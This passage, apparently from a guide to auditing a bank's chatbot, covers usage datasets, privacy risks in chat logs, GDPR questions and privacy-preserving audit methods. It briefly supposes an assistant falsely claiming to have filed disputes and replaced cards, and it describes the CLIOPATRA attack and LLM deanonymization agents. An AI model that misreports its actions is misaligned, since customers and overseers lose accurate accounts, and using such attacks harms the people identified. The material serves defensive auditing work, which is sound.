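| WildChat-4.8M | The same service, with newer models added | 2023 to July 2025 | 3.2 million conversations |
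| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing models, and a related demonstration | April to August 2023 | 1 million conversations |
| Arena Human Preference 140K | Comparisons on the updated Arena site | April to July 2025 | 135,634 votes with transcripts |
| ShareChat | Public links to chats with five commercial chatbots | April 2023 to October 2025 | 142,808 conversations |

Much of WildChat-4.8M, which looks like the natural replacement for the original, is not conversation. Hicke and Tomlinson found that 39% of it consists of templates, which they defined as 500-character openings shared by at least 100 conversations. Programs probably sent many of these. The most common template, instructions for a chatbot called Zexy in a gaming group, accounts for 200,698 conversations. The worst spikes in templates came after September 2024, so an auditor who kept only the newest conversations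 would get the most templates.

The public version also omits conversations that a toxicity filter flagged, so it contains 3.2 million conversations rather than the 4.8 million in the dataset's name. An auditor who used it to estimate how often a model produces disallowed content would miss many of the requests most likely to elicit such content.

*ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) contains conversations from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Perplexity and Grok and preserves features such as citations and visible reasoning, which makes it closer to the products people now use. But users chose to share these conversations, and people are more likely to share a funny or impressive answer than a dull one about a card payment.

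In *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, Suh and Chang (2026) measured how much such datasets differ. They trained a classifier to identify which of seven datasets a conversation came from, using only the user's messages. It was right 53% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing.

Selecting WildChat conversations to match a bank's mix of topics would leave most of the differences in place, judging by a similar test by Suh and Chang. For three pairs of datasets, they selected conversations so that the two datasets in each pair matched in subject, type of task, kinds of follow-up message and length. The classifier's accuracy fell by only 3 to 6 percentage points, to between 75% and 83%, where guessing would give 50%.

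These differences can change a test's result. Suh and Chang trained a simulated user on each dataset, then had each simulated user bring the same 100 math problems to the same assistant. The assistant succeeded in 9.6% of conversations with the user trained on WildChat and 26.8% with the user trained on ShareChat. The study measured success at math, not safety, but the gap is a good reason to repeat a safety test on a second dataset before trusting the result.

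### Donated conversations

Researchers can also ask people to share their chat histories, usually for a small payment. Anybody with a budget and a lawful way to store the data can do this, and the conversations can be very recent.

*Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) describes 138,000 conversations from 300 ChatGPT users, dating from December 2022 to January 2026. Donors received 5 dollars for their conversations and 3 dollars for other files, including uploaded PDFs and images, so the collection can show how people use attachments, which OpenAI's sample cannot. But donors needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, so the collection leaves out light users. A bank's assistant will probably have many customers who ask one question and don't come back for months.

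*When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) uses a larger panel from a company that recruits and pays volunteers. The data include more than 1.1 million prompts from 2,626 people in the United States, who shared their ChatGPT and Gemini histories from July to October 2025. Collecting each person's whole history makes people less likely to donate only the interesting parts, although those with something to hide can still refuse to join.

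Donors who pick individual conversations give a more selective sample, and the transcripts may lack information an auditor needs to replay them. In *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), users of the companion chatbots Replika and Character.AI donated 553 transcripts. The researchers kept 145 and discarded the rest as too short or as roleplay unconnected to the user's real identity. The transcripts also lacked the settings that users and platforms had given each character. Replaying a bank conversation without the bank's system prompt would have the same problem, because the rules against investment advice would be missing.

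### People recruited to use the system

Recruiting people to try the assistant avoids the problem of missing settings, because the auditor controls the system and can record everything. It also works before launch. *When Chatbots Accommodate* includes a second study in which 110 participants talked to a test chatbot once a week for four weeks, producing 386 transcripts. An auditor can run a new study whenever they want recent data, but each one costs money and leaves out people who don't have time or don't want to take part.

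The instructions participants receive make a great difference. HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset, contains conversations by paid workers, some of whom were told to provoke harmful replies. Suh and Chang's classifier recognized HH-RLHF more easily than any of the other six datasets. The simulated user trained on it was also the worst at predicting what people wrote in the other six.

An auditor who wants realistic messages should let participants bring their own questions. A participant given a card that reads "dispute a charge of 40 dollars" will write about a disputed charge, but the message can't show how often customers dispute charges or what they forget to mention when they do.

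### How use has changed since WildChat

Comparing WildChat's topics with those in a recent study would not reliably show how use has changed, because the categories are too inconsistent. Even three analyses of much the same dataset differ. Zhao and colleagues classified 61.9% of a sample of English conversations as creative writing or help with writing. Willison (2024) quotes a *Washington Post* analysis of 458 WildChat queries that put creative writing and roleplay at 21%, homework at 18% and work at 15%. The first two analyses found that about 7% concerned coding, half of Hicke and Tomlinson's figure for occasional users.

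Studies that apply one method at two dates are more informative. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that the share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to more than 70% in the year to mid-2025. Use of Bing Copilot changed even faster. From the start of April to the end of September 2024, simple factual questions fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of its conversations, while requests to write or edit text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%.

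Hicke and Tomlinson found that individual Copilot users hardly changed their habits over this period. Most of the change came from new users who wanted different things. A sample can therefore become outdated even if everyone in it behaves as before.

Emotional conversations may also have become more common since WildChat was collected. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) found that posts in a Reddit forum about using ChatGPT for therapy or companionship began to rise almost immediately after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, the month the original WildChat collection ended. Reddit posts are only an indirect measure of what people say to a chatbot, but an auditor testing for replies that encourage emotional dependence should still look for conversations newer than WildChat's.

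For a bank, the growth of serious requests may matter more. The Stanford group in Anthropic's pilot found that over half of the Claude conversations it studied involved consequential tasks, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo. Such tasks were most common when people wanted professional guidance, particularly on legal or financial questions. Claude itself classified the conversations, and the percentages can depend on how the researchers worded their questions.

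No single dataset covers all these changes, so the AI Observatory, a project by researchers at MIT, Stanford and elsewhere, combined 24,521 conversations from seven existing datasets. Shayne Longpre, who co-led the project, says in MIT Media Lab's *We still don’t know how people are really using AI* that "no single company report tells the whole story."

### What the bank should use before launch

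The bank's best choice before launch is a pilot with a few hundred customers who bring their own questions and agree to let testers read their messages. A pilot with employees would be quicker, but employees know the bank's policies and would often be testing instead of asking for help, like the teachers who built *EduWild*'s chatbots.

The bank would learn much more from a pilot about its mix of traffic than about its failure rate. At the rate assumed earlier, 1,000 pilot messages would probably contain no failures, which is too few for a useful estimate. But if 49 of the 1,000 contained pasted documents, the bank could be fairly confident that the true share among customers like those in the pilot was between about 3.6% and 6.2%. It could then test that kind of message more heavily.

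Volunteers are likely to be keener on chatbots than the average customer, and Copilot's history suggests that later users will want different things. If the bank has permission, it can partly check for these differences using records of customers' calls and written chats with its human staff, which include people who would never join a pilot. These records are better evidence of what customers ask about than of how they would phrase it to a chatbot.

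WildChat is worth adding as a cheap test for faults that have little to do with banking, such as harassment or bad advice about self-harm. The bank could also use its pilot to choose more suitable public conversations. Suh and Chang trained a classifier to recognize a target dataset, then picked conversations from other datasets with probability proportional to

$$w(c) = \frac{s(c)}{1 - s(c)}$$

where *s*(*c*) is the classifier's estimate of the probability that conversation *c* belongs to the target. Simulated users trained on this selection predicted the target's messages better than those trained on a random selection of the same size. The classifier doesn't need much data. In a test with three datasets, 400 conversations from each gave 65% accuracy, compared with 73% from 40,000. But Suh and Chang did not test whether the method improves estimates of failure rates, and it can't find conversations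 that the public datasets don't contain. Hardly anyone on Hugging Face would have asked about a disputed charge at this particular bank.

Once the assistant is available to all customers, its own logs should replace the pilot within weeks. When customers first open the assistant, the bank should ask for permission to use their logs for testing, and count how many refuse.

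## Identify how a usage sample can harm the people in it

To dispute a charge, a customer might have to explain that it came from a fertility clinic and that her husband doesn't know about it. If the bank copies this conversation into a usage sample, its testers, contractors and the company that runs the grader may read it, and one of them could know her. If the sample leaked, her husband or a blackmailer could read it too. The husband is also in the sample, and nobody asked for his permission.

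### What people tell chatbots

*Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people disclose such things in WildChat, whose users had agreed to have their chats published. The researchers sampled 5,000 English conversations, at most one from each IP address. They used a commercial Microsoft detector to find personal details, such as names and email addresses, and GPT-4 to label each conversation's task and any sensitive topics. When they checked 20 of GPT-4's labels in each category by hand, almost nine in ten were right.

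The detector found personal details in more than 70% of users' queries, even though WildChat's creators had already used another tool to remove them. This figure overstates how many real people the dataset exposes, because it includes the names of organizations and fictional characters, and because the detector sometimes mistook computer code for web addresses. The detector also mislabeled every string it identified as an international bank account number. Most were access tokens for online services, which could also cause harm if misused.

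Personal details appeared in 48% of translation requests and 16% of code-editing requests. The researchers found these rates surprisingly high. Both are below the overall figure, so they may cover fewer kinds of detail.

Almost 15% of the queries touched on sensitive topics, like drug use or sexual preferences, that such detectors aren't designed to catch. One user asked what an abbreviation for a fee on an HSBC bank statement meant. An associate professor who wanted a recommendation letter for a student gave the student's courses and score, which put the student at risk even though only the professor had agreed to publication.

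WildChat may contain more of this material than most logs. Mireshghallah and colleagues suggest that some people used its chatbot to keep sensitive or forbidden requests away from their own OpenAI accounts. A bank's logs would contain far less erotic fiction but more about debts, divorces and unexplained payments. The bank also knows which customer wrote each message.

### Why removing names is not enough

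De-identification means removing names, account numbers and other details that point to a person. What remains can still identify someone, because details that are harmless separately may fit only one person when combined. Suppose a customer mentions that she is a vet, that she got divorced this year and that she has twins. If her town has 40,000 people, of whom 1 in 1,000 is a vet, 1 in 50 got divorced this year and 1 in 50 has twins, the expected number of people who fit all three descriptions by chance is

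$$40{,}000 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{50} \times \frac{1}{50} = 0.016$$

The figures are invented, and the calculation assumes the three facts are unrelated. But the expected number is so far below one that she is almost certainly the only match.

Identifying someone from their posts used to require a patient investigator. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model could do it. The researchers chose 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, so they knew who each user was. A model summarized each person's posts, and the researchers had names, handles and other direct identifiers removed from the summary. An agent with web search then tried to identify the person. It correctly identified 226 of the 338 users, or 67%, and 90% of the names it gave were right.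 Each attempt cost between 1 and 4 dollars.

These people were easier to find than most because they hadn't tried to hide who they were. A harder test used interviews with 125 scientists, which Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. The agent tried to identify 33 scientists who had discussed their past research. The researchers themselves judged nine of its answers right and two wrong. It gave no name for the other 22.

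Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, extended this to all 1,250 of Anthropic's published interviews, which also cover creative workers and other occupations. They found 43 matches (3.4%). The true number of identifiable people could be higher, because there is no list of names to check against.

To get around that problem, Wen and Li generated 822 artificial interviews from facts about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. The five most successful combinations of model and settings each identified 47–48% of these people. The researchers then masked the names of people, places, organizations and the like in a sample of interviews whose subjects models had identified. At least one model still identified the person in 85.3% of the sample. The sample contained only people whom the models could already find, all of whom had public web pages, so the 85.3% figure can't be applied to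 all conversations. But it is good evidence that masking names does little to protect people who are easy to find.

The models' confidence was also a good indicator of whether their answers were right. For six of the combinations, the names given with high confidence were right 89–97% of the time. A thief with a stolen sample could run every conversation through such a model and keep only the confident answers, so a low average identification rate would do little to protect the people named in them.

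A bank customer who asks how to replace a lost card gives a model almost nothing to search for. The risk of being identified is greater for a doctor or a local politician whose work is described online, and for anyone whose messages a tester can read together. An identifier that links a customer's messages lets a reader combine what she said in March with what she said in June. The bank could keep the link for its statistics without showing readers the messages side by side. Even then, a neighbor or former husband might recognize her from a single message without searching the web.

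### Contractors who read ChatGPT conversations

In September 2026, 404 Media reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. According to *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), the aim was to improve the model, for example by making it less likely to flatter users. An audit for vulnerabilities has a different aim but could expose people in much the same way, because outsiders would read whole conversations.

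The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI says it tries to remove personal information before they see a conversation, though it acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, adds that contractors can see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes includes what the person has used the chatbot for and where they may live. This partly defeats the purpose of hiding the username, because these details make a person easier to identify.

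OpenAI uses a model called Privacy Filter to remove personal information. On the model's page, OpenAI warns that the filter can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when it has limited context. A short message to a bank may provide very little context.

When 404 Media asked where OpenAI tells users that people may read their chats, the company didn't answer. After publication, it pointed to a help page. Anthropic also uses human reviewers, but only for users who have switched on a setting that allows it, and Google's Gemini displays a notice that humans review some saved chats. Two ChatGPT users have since filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI misled them about how private their conversations were, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. Whatever the court decides, a bank that wants its customers' trust should mention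 human readers where customers start a chat rather than on a help page.

### Twenty million conversations for a lawsuit

A court can order a company to hand over conversations it never planned to share. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for training its models on their work and for reproducing it in ChatGPT's replies. To find out how often ChatGPT reproduces their work, they asked for 120 million conversations, then accepted OpenAI's offer of a sample of 20 million.

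The conversations date from December 2022 to November 2024. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that the order did not affect business or API customers, such as the bank. The law firm Anderson Kill says temporary and deleted chats were also excluded.

In October 2025, OpenAI offered to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work, but the publishers wanted all of it. In November, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations in de-identified form, and District Judge Sidney Stein affirmed her decision on January 5, 2026.

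#### The case for handing over only relevant conversations

In its brief to Stein, OpenAI (2025) argued that de-identification leaves in place information that is private but doesn't identify anyone, such as medical details or a trading strategy. The users were not part of the lawsuit and had no chance to object. OpenAI also pointed out that de-identified text can still be traced to people. In 2006, AOL released the search queries of 650,000 users without their names, and two reporters from the Times itself identified one of them.

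OpenAI proposed instead to search for passages that matched the publishers' articles. The publishers and their expert had estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations would be relevant, or 200 to 1,200 out of 20 million. For the rest, OpenAI proposed using classifiers to count different kinds of use without anybody reading the text.

#### Why the judges ordered the whole sample

Wang also considered conversations without any copied text relevant because of OpenAI's defense. The company relies on fair use, a US legal doctrine that permits some uses of copyrighted work without permission, and part of its argument is that people mostly use ChatGPT for things unrelated to the publishers' work.

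National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the three safeguards that Wang considered sufficient: the sample was a tiny part of the tens of billions of logs OpenAI held, the company would de-identify it, and a protective order restricted what the recipients could do with it. OpenAI replied that a protective order doesn't prevent the first disclosure, to the other side's lawyers and experts.

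OpenAI also cited an earlier case in which an appeals court had protected irrelevant wiretapped calls. Stein thought the comparison was weak because those recordings were secret and possibly illegal, whereas ChatGPT users had given their messages to OpenAI voluntarily.

Neither judge found that OpenAI's search would have failed. Stein held that Wang had no duty to choose the least intrusive method or to explain why she had rejected OpenAI's proposal. The National Law Review article offers a possible reason for preferring the whole sample: when one side controls the search, the other can't check whether the results are complete. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes Stein's conclusion that Wang's rulings were "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law," which is a lower standard than being the best way to protect users.

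An auditor shares some of the publishers' needs. A search finds only the faults that somebody thought to search for, and calculating a failure rate requires a count of the conversations without a fault, though not their text. An auditor who already knows which fault to measure therefore has a weaker case for reading everything than one looking for unknown faults.

#### Later orders and accusations

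The limit on the sample's size didn't last. On March 9, 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). These logs predate a filter the company installed to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text.

In July, the publishers asked the court to penalize OpenAI. The News Plaintiffs (2026) accuse it of deleting or compressing billions of conversations, replacing millions of those they had selected, and removing so much from the sample of 20 million that it became "unusable." They also say that OpenAI already had de-identified logs it could search. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*, says this alleged collection held about 78 million conversations. These are one side's accusations. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI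 quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that in early November the parties were still waiting for a ruling on whether the judge could decide the case without a trial.

Even if the publishers are wrong about OpenAI, de-identification can remove too much as well as too little. If the bank deleted every date from its customers' messages, testers couldn't tell whether the assistant had correctly applied the 60-day limit on disputes.

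The case also gives the bank a reason to keep its sample small and delete it promptly, because a court might demand any copy. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, argues in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* (2025) that companies shouldn't keep data longer than they need it. But the bank may have to stop deleting data once a lawsuit begins.

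### What permission to improve a model covers

OpenAI's replay study used conversations from people who let the company use their data to improve its models. According to ConductAtlas's summary of OpenAI's privacy policy, the company may train on users' prompts and files unless they opt out. Some people in the study may therefore never have decided whether to allow this.

Most users would probably expect "model improvement" to include OpenAI testing its own next model. They have less reason to expect an outside auditor, who may keep a separate copy, choose the questions and publish the results. Contractors who follow OpenAI's instructions fit that expectation better, though the reaction to Project Lily suggests that many users didn't expect them either. Anthropic avoided part of this problem by giving outside researchers only categories and percentages.

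The bank can't rely on permission its customers gave to a model provider. A customer who left a setting on in ChatGPT hasn't agreed to anything about the bank's assistant, even if both use the same model. The bank needs its own consent wording, such as "An outside company may read this chat to check our assistant for mistakes." Customers who refuse should still be able to use the assistant.

Even clear permission covers only the person who gives it, not the other people mentioned in the chat.

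### Questions under European data-protection law

If the bank has customers in the European Union, it must comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The bank's lawyers would have to apply the rules to its test, but the main questions are predictable.

The GDPR requires a legal basis for any use of personal data. For testing, the most likely are the customer's consent and the bank's legitimate interests, which the bank must weigh against the customer's own. Customers can withdraw consent, so the bank would need a way to find their messages again, even in a de-identified sample. If the bank relies on legitimate interests, customers have a right to object.

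A company that collects data for one purpose also can't freely use it for an incompatible one. Checking the assistant for wrong answers is close to the reason customers wrote to it. Publishing their chats, or using them to train an unrelated product, would be much harder to justify.

Some information has extra protection, including details about health, religion, political opinions, trade union membership and sex life. The bank can't rely on legitimate interests alone to use it, and would also need explicit consent or another specific exception. An account balance doesn't have this extra protection, but a payment to a clinic, a church or a union can reveal information that does.

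The hardest question may be whether de-identified chats are still personal data. They are if someone could identify the person by means they are reasonably likely to use, given the cost and time required. An attack that costs a few dollars makes it harder to call a chat anonymous. The answer can also depend on who holds the text. The bank could probably match a disputed charge to an account in seconds, while an auditor without the bank's records might be unable to.

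The bank should still tell customers about the auditor when it collects their messages, even if the auditor will never learn their names. Constantin describes *EDPS v SRB*, a September 2025 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice held that the duty to inform people applies before any transfer. The duty depends on the position of the organization that collects the data, not on whether the recipient can identify anyone.

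### What to settle before copying a log

The bank and its auditor should have written answers to these questions before anybody makes a copy:

- Does the test need the text of real conversations, or would counts be enough?
- Where did the bank tell customers that outsiders might read their chats, and what happens to the chats of those who refuse?
- Will the sample include conversations about health, or about people other than the customer?
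- Who will read the text, and what should they do if they recognize someone?
- Which companies will receive it, including the providers of the model and the grader, and may they store it or train on it?
- Does the auditor's contract forbid attempts to identify customers?
- If a customer withdraws permission, can the bank remove her messages from every copy?
- What will a tester do on finding a message from someone who is being defrauded or is thinking of suicide?
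- When will each copy be deleted, and who will check that it has been?
- If the sample leaks, who will tell the customers?

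## Test on conversations without exposing them

Answering the first question on that list, whether the test needs the text of real conversations, can settle several of the others. An auditor can learn how often the bank's assistant gives investment advice without seeing private details, such as a customer's mention of a fertility clinic, because the bank's own software can read the conversations and send the auditor a count.

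This is one of four main ways to give an auditor something to work with while keeping most or all of the text private.

| Arrangement | Who must be trusted | What could leak | Faults it tends to hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company runs the auditor's test and returns totals | The company, to use the whole log and report honestly | Facts about one person, if somebody compares several exact totals | Any fault the auditor didn't ask about |
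| The auditor works inside a secured environment | The auditor's staff, or the maker of the hardware if a program does the reading | Whatever a reader remembers or a program's answers reveal | Faults too rare to meet in the time allowed |
| The auditor sees machine-written summaries of groups of conversations | The company, and the models that write and check the summaries | Private details that survive the summarizing | Rare faults, and faults spread over many subjects |
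| The auditor receives synthetic conversations modelled on real ones | The company, to train the generator properly | Passages the generator has memorized | Faults set off by unusual messages |

### The company runs the test and returns totals

The auditor writes the grader's instructions, and the bank checks that they don't single out a customer. The bank then runs the grader on its log and sends back the number of conversations and failures. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with PETs*, by OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for this kind of work, describes the same steps. The owner approves the questions, and the researcher learns only the answers.

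*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes a 2023 project in which OpenMined and the French video platform Dailymotion let outside researchers study the effects of the platform's algorithms. The researchers used records of which videos people were shown without seeing the records themselves, which also spared both sides an extensive legal review. *OpenMined*, a case study on the UK government's website, concludes that privacy is no longer a legitimate barrier to outside oversight of AI systems. That conclusion is too strong for chat logs. A program can count video views exactly, but deciding whether a reply amounts to investment advice takes judgment, and an auditor who can't read the replies can't see where the grader went wrong.

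Anthropic ran into this problem in its pilot with outside researchers. It warns that if a question requires Claude to name something wrong in every conversation, Claude will find something, however small. Claude may describe ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice." At the bank, it could likewise describe a correct explanation of overdraft fees as unauthorized financial advice. Anthropic recommends giving the model an explicit "nothing notable" option.

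Exact totals can also expose people. In an example from Anthropic, a report on 100 conversations leaves out any category with too few users, but lists 70% as low frustration and 29% as medium. The one remaining conversation must have shown high frustration. Readers can also subtract the totals in one report from those in another. If the bank reports 24 failures among all its customers and 23 among those outside one village, the village has one customer with that problem, and her neighbors may know who she is.

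### Differential privacy and a fault that appears 24 times

Differential privacy prevents this kind of subtraction by adding random noise to the results. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, give the standard definition. Let *M* be a randomized procedure that turns a set of conversations into a published result, and let *x* and *x*′ be two sets that differ by one record. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results *E*,

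$$\Pr[M(x) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(x') \in E] + \delta$$

ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and a smaller ε means stronger protection. δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for cases in which the limit fails, and it can be zero. To protect a person rather than a single conversation, the bank has to count everything that person contributed as one record.

With ε = 1 and δ = 0, no published result can be more than *e* (about 2.7) times as likely with a customer's data as without it. Suppose the customer's husband thinks there is a 50% chance that her conversation is in the log. Nothing the bank publishes can raise his estimate above 73%. With ε = 5, the limit is 99.3%, which is too high to protect her much.

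Now suppose a fault appears in 24 of the bank's 100,000 conversations, about the rate assumed earlier for its assistant. The bank publishes the count plus a random number from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away equally on both sides. If one person may contribute at most *k* conversations, the noise has

$$\text{standard deviation} = \sqrt{2}\,\frac{k}{\varepsilon}$$

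With ε = 1 and one conversation per person, the standard deviation of the noise is about 1.4. If one person may contribute ten conversations, it is about 14, because removing that person could change the count by ten. The table shows the range that would contain 95% of the published counts.

| True count | One conversation per person | Up to ten per person |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 21 to 27 | −6 to 54 |
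| 2,400 | 2,397 to 2,403 | 2,370 to 2,430 |

The noise is the same size for both faults, so it barely affects the count for the common one but can obscure the rare one. If each person can contribute up to ten conversations, the bank would publish zero or a negative number for the rare fault about once in 22 tries. If the rare fault's count doubled from 24 to 48 after an update, the rise would be only slightly larger than the standard deviation of the noise in the difference, which is 20.

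Counting more faults makes this worse, because one conversation can show several. If the test covers 20 faults and each person may contribute ten conversations, one customer could change the counts by 200 in total, and the standard deviation would rise to about 280. The bank could keep only one randomly chosen conversation per customer, but then a daily user would count no more than someone who tried the assistant once.

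Minimum group sizes are cruder. If the bank publishes nothing about groups of fewer than 50 conversations, a fault with 24 cases goes unreported. The bank would need about 208,000 conversations to expect 50 cases, and those cases would still have to fall into the same group.

Some private systems use noise and a minimum together. When software discovers categories in the data, even a category's name can give someone away, so the system publishes only those whose noisy count passes a threshold. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *SHIP*, use

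$$\tau = 1 + \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\delta)$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, this time from a normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If δ is 1 in 100,000 and σ is 1, the threshold is about 5, and a category with 24 cases easily passes. But an analyst who asks about 25 attributes at four levels of detail has to divide the same privacy allowance among 100 steps, which makes σ ten times as large and cuts δ to 1 in 10 million for each step. The threshold rises to about 53, and the category has only a 0.2% chance of appearing.

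Auditors should therefore name whatever faults they can before looking at the data. The name of a category chosen this way can't identify anyone, so the bank can publish the category's noisy count even if it is low.

### The auditor works inside a secured environment

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends giving auditors deep access to a company's systems and internal records, with the depth depending on the risk. To keep that access secure, the company can issue auditors monitored devices or have them work at its own offices. At the bank, an auditor might read conversations on a computer without an internet connection and leave with notes that the bank has checked.

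Having a person read real conversations in full is the best way to find faults nobody has named. It also exposes customers the most, because the reader can't be made to forget private details, such as a mention of a fertility clinic. Reading is also slow. At one conversation a minute, an auditor gets through 480 in an eight-hour day, so a fault that appears 24 times in 100,000 conversations would turn up about once every nine working days. The auditor therefore needs a grader to pick out suspicious conversations first.

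A program can do the reading instead, inside a trusted execution environment (or secure enclave), a protected area of a computer that even the computer's owner can't look into. The environment can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of exactly which program is running. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) puts an auditing model inside this environment. The verifier's program sends it a limited number of questions, choosing each one based on the previous answer, and the model returns a signed verdict of true, false, unsure or error. An auditor of the bank could ask whether any reply reveals another customer's balance. A badly chosen question could still extract something private, which is one reason to limit the number of questions.

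Several pilots have tested secure enclaves, but with prepared test prompts rather than usage data. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a small experiment with staff from the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic, in which an open-source model stood in for Anthropic's own. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports a later test in which the AI auditing organization AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute each ran unreleased prompts on a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Neither could see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the replies. In NIST's *Announcement*, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation says it will work with OpenMined on similar methods.

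A bank that replays its customers' messages through a provider's new model normally has to send them to the provider. With the Gemini set-up, the bank could run the replay in a secure enclave and get the new model's replies without the provider reading the messages.

### Clio and its summaries of groups

The Stanford, Oxford and METR groups in Anthropic's pilot received summaries from a tool called Anthropic Insights, formerly Clio. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

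1. A small model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted, leaving out names and other identifying details. The clinic dispute might become "The user wants to dispute a card charge from a medical provider."
2. A second model turns each answer into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning. An algorithm called k-means then groups answers whose numbers are close together.
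3. Clio discards groups with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A larger model reads a sample of answers from each remaining group, along with some from neighboring groups for contrast, and writes a title and a two-sentence description.
5. Another model checks the description for private information, and Clio removes any group that fails.

Clio also sorts the groups into broader categories, so an analyst can start with one such as "writing assistance" and then look at the groups within it. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices.

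Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 synthetic conversations in 15 languages whose subjects they already knew. Clio assigned 94% of them to the correct one of 20 broad subjects, compared with 5% for random guessing. It was correct for 84% of a set of conversations about harmful subjects. They think this lower accuracy was partly because Claude wrote evasively about such material, both in the test conversations and in the summaries. They also compared 200 real conversations with their summaries and found 96% of the summaries accurate. Most of the errors were in long conversations on several subjects, where the summary left some out.

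These are good results for identifying what conversations are about, but an auditor needs to find faults in the model's behavior. Anthropic says that nobody validated questions about behavior in this way, and that the published accuracy figures shouldn't be used to support answers to them. It also advises against using the groups to measure how common a harm is. Two runs on the same data give different groups, and the instructions encourage Claude to describe harmful behavior clearly, so a group's title can sound worse than most of its conversations. Anthropic recommends classifiers with fixed categories for measuring how often something happens.

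Even a common fault may not get a group of its own. Suppose the bank's assistant falsely claims to have filed disputes, replaced cards and reversed fees. A run that groups conversations by what the customer wanted would divide these among three groups with harmless titles. Tamkin and colleagues say Clio is not useful for rare faults, because it finds only patterns that recur across many conversations. When Anthropic's safety staff look for misuse, they switch off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and they can trace the results to individual accounts, which an outside auditor can't do.

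In reviewing results for the pilot's outside researchers, Anthropic also altered or removed 1.8% to 3.3% of the groups in each study, covering about 3% to 4% of the conversations. It shared most descriptions of misuse but withheld descriptions of how users had got around its safeguards. Withholding these makes sense for a public release, but they are what somebody testing for vulnerabilities would most want to see. Anthropic (2026) also found the pilot slow and expensive, partly because every set of results needed a privacy review.

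### Whether private details survive the summaries

Tamkin and colleagues used a model to look for private information at each stage of Clio's processing of 5,000 real conversations. The model found some in about 10% of the conversations and about 1.5% of the individual summaries. It scored every group description 4 or 5 for privacy on a five-point scale, where 3 was acceptable. The same kind of model performs Clio's last privacy check, so the check and the measurement could both miss anything that kind of model tends to overlook.

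Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) found in *CLIOPATRA* that Clio's privacy check can miss private information. They attacked a local copy of Clio, using made-up medical chats mixed with conversations from WildChat. Their attacker knew a person's age, gender and one symptom, and could add conversations to the sample. When Claude models ran the system on 1,000 conversations, the attacker identified the disease of 39% of targets, compared with 22% by guessing from the known facts alone. In a related test with four families of models, the privacy check flagged none of the 163 summaries from which the attacker had confidently extracted a disease.

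Anthropic had a privacy team at Imperial College London examine the pilot's results before publication. With two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, the team could not identify any user, though it linked one group to a popular open-source project. Anthropic considers attacks with planted conversations possible but impractical, because an outsider wouldn't know when researchers were sampling or what they were asking, and the planted conversations would have to be randomly selected from a very large volume of traffic. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the researchers in a study, or people they know, might know its timing and questions.

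The size of the log matters a lot. When Annamalai and colleagues increased the sample from 1,000 conversations to 100,000, the share of targets whose disease the attacker could confidently extract fell from 26% to 2%. Anthropic's argument is therefore fairly strong for Claude's traffic but much weaker for a bank with a few thousand conversations. Anthropic also plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially. This should protect users better, but it will also hide more of the rare faults.

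### Summaries with differential privacy

Urania, from Google, is a version of Clio with a mathematical privacy guarantee. It groups conversations with a differentially private form of k-means, adds noise to each group's size and skips groups below a threshold. A model then chooses up to five words from a fixed list to describe each sampled conversation. Urania adds noise to the word counts, and another model writes the group's summary from only the most frequent words. This second model receives no conversations or descriptions of individual conversations, so it has no private details to repeat.

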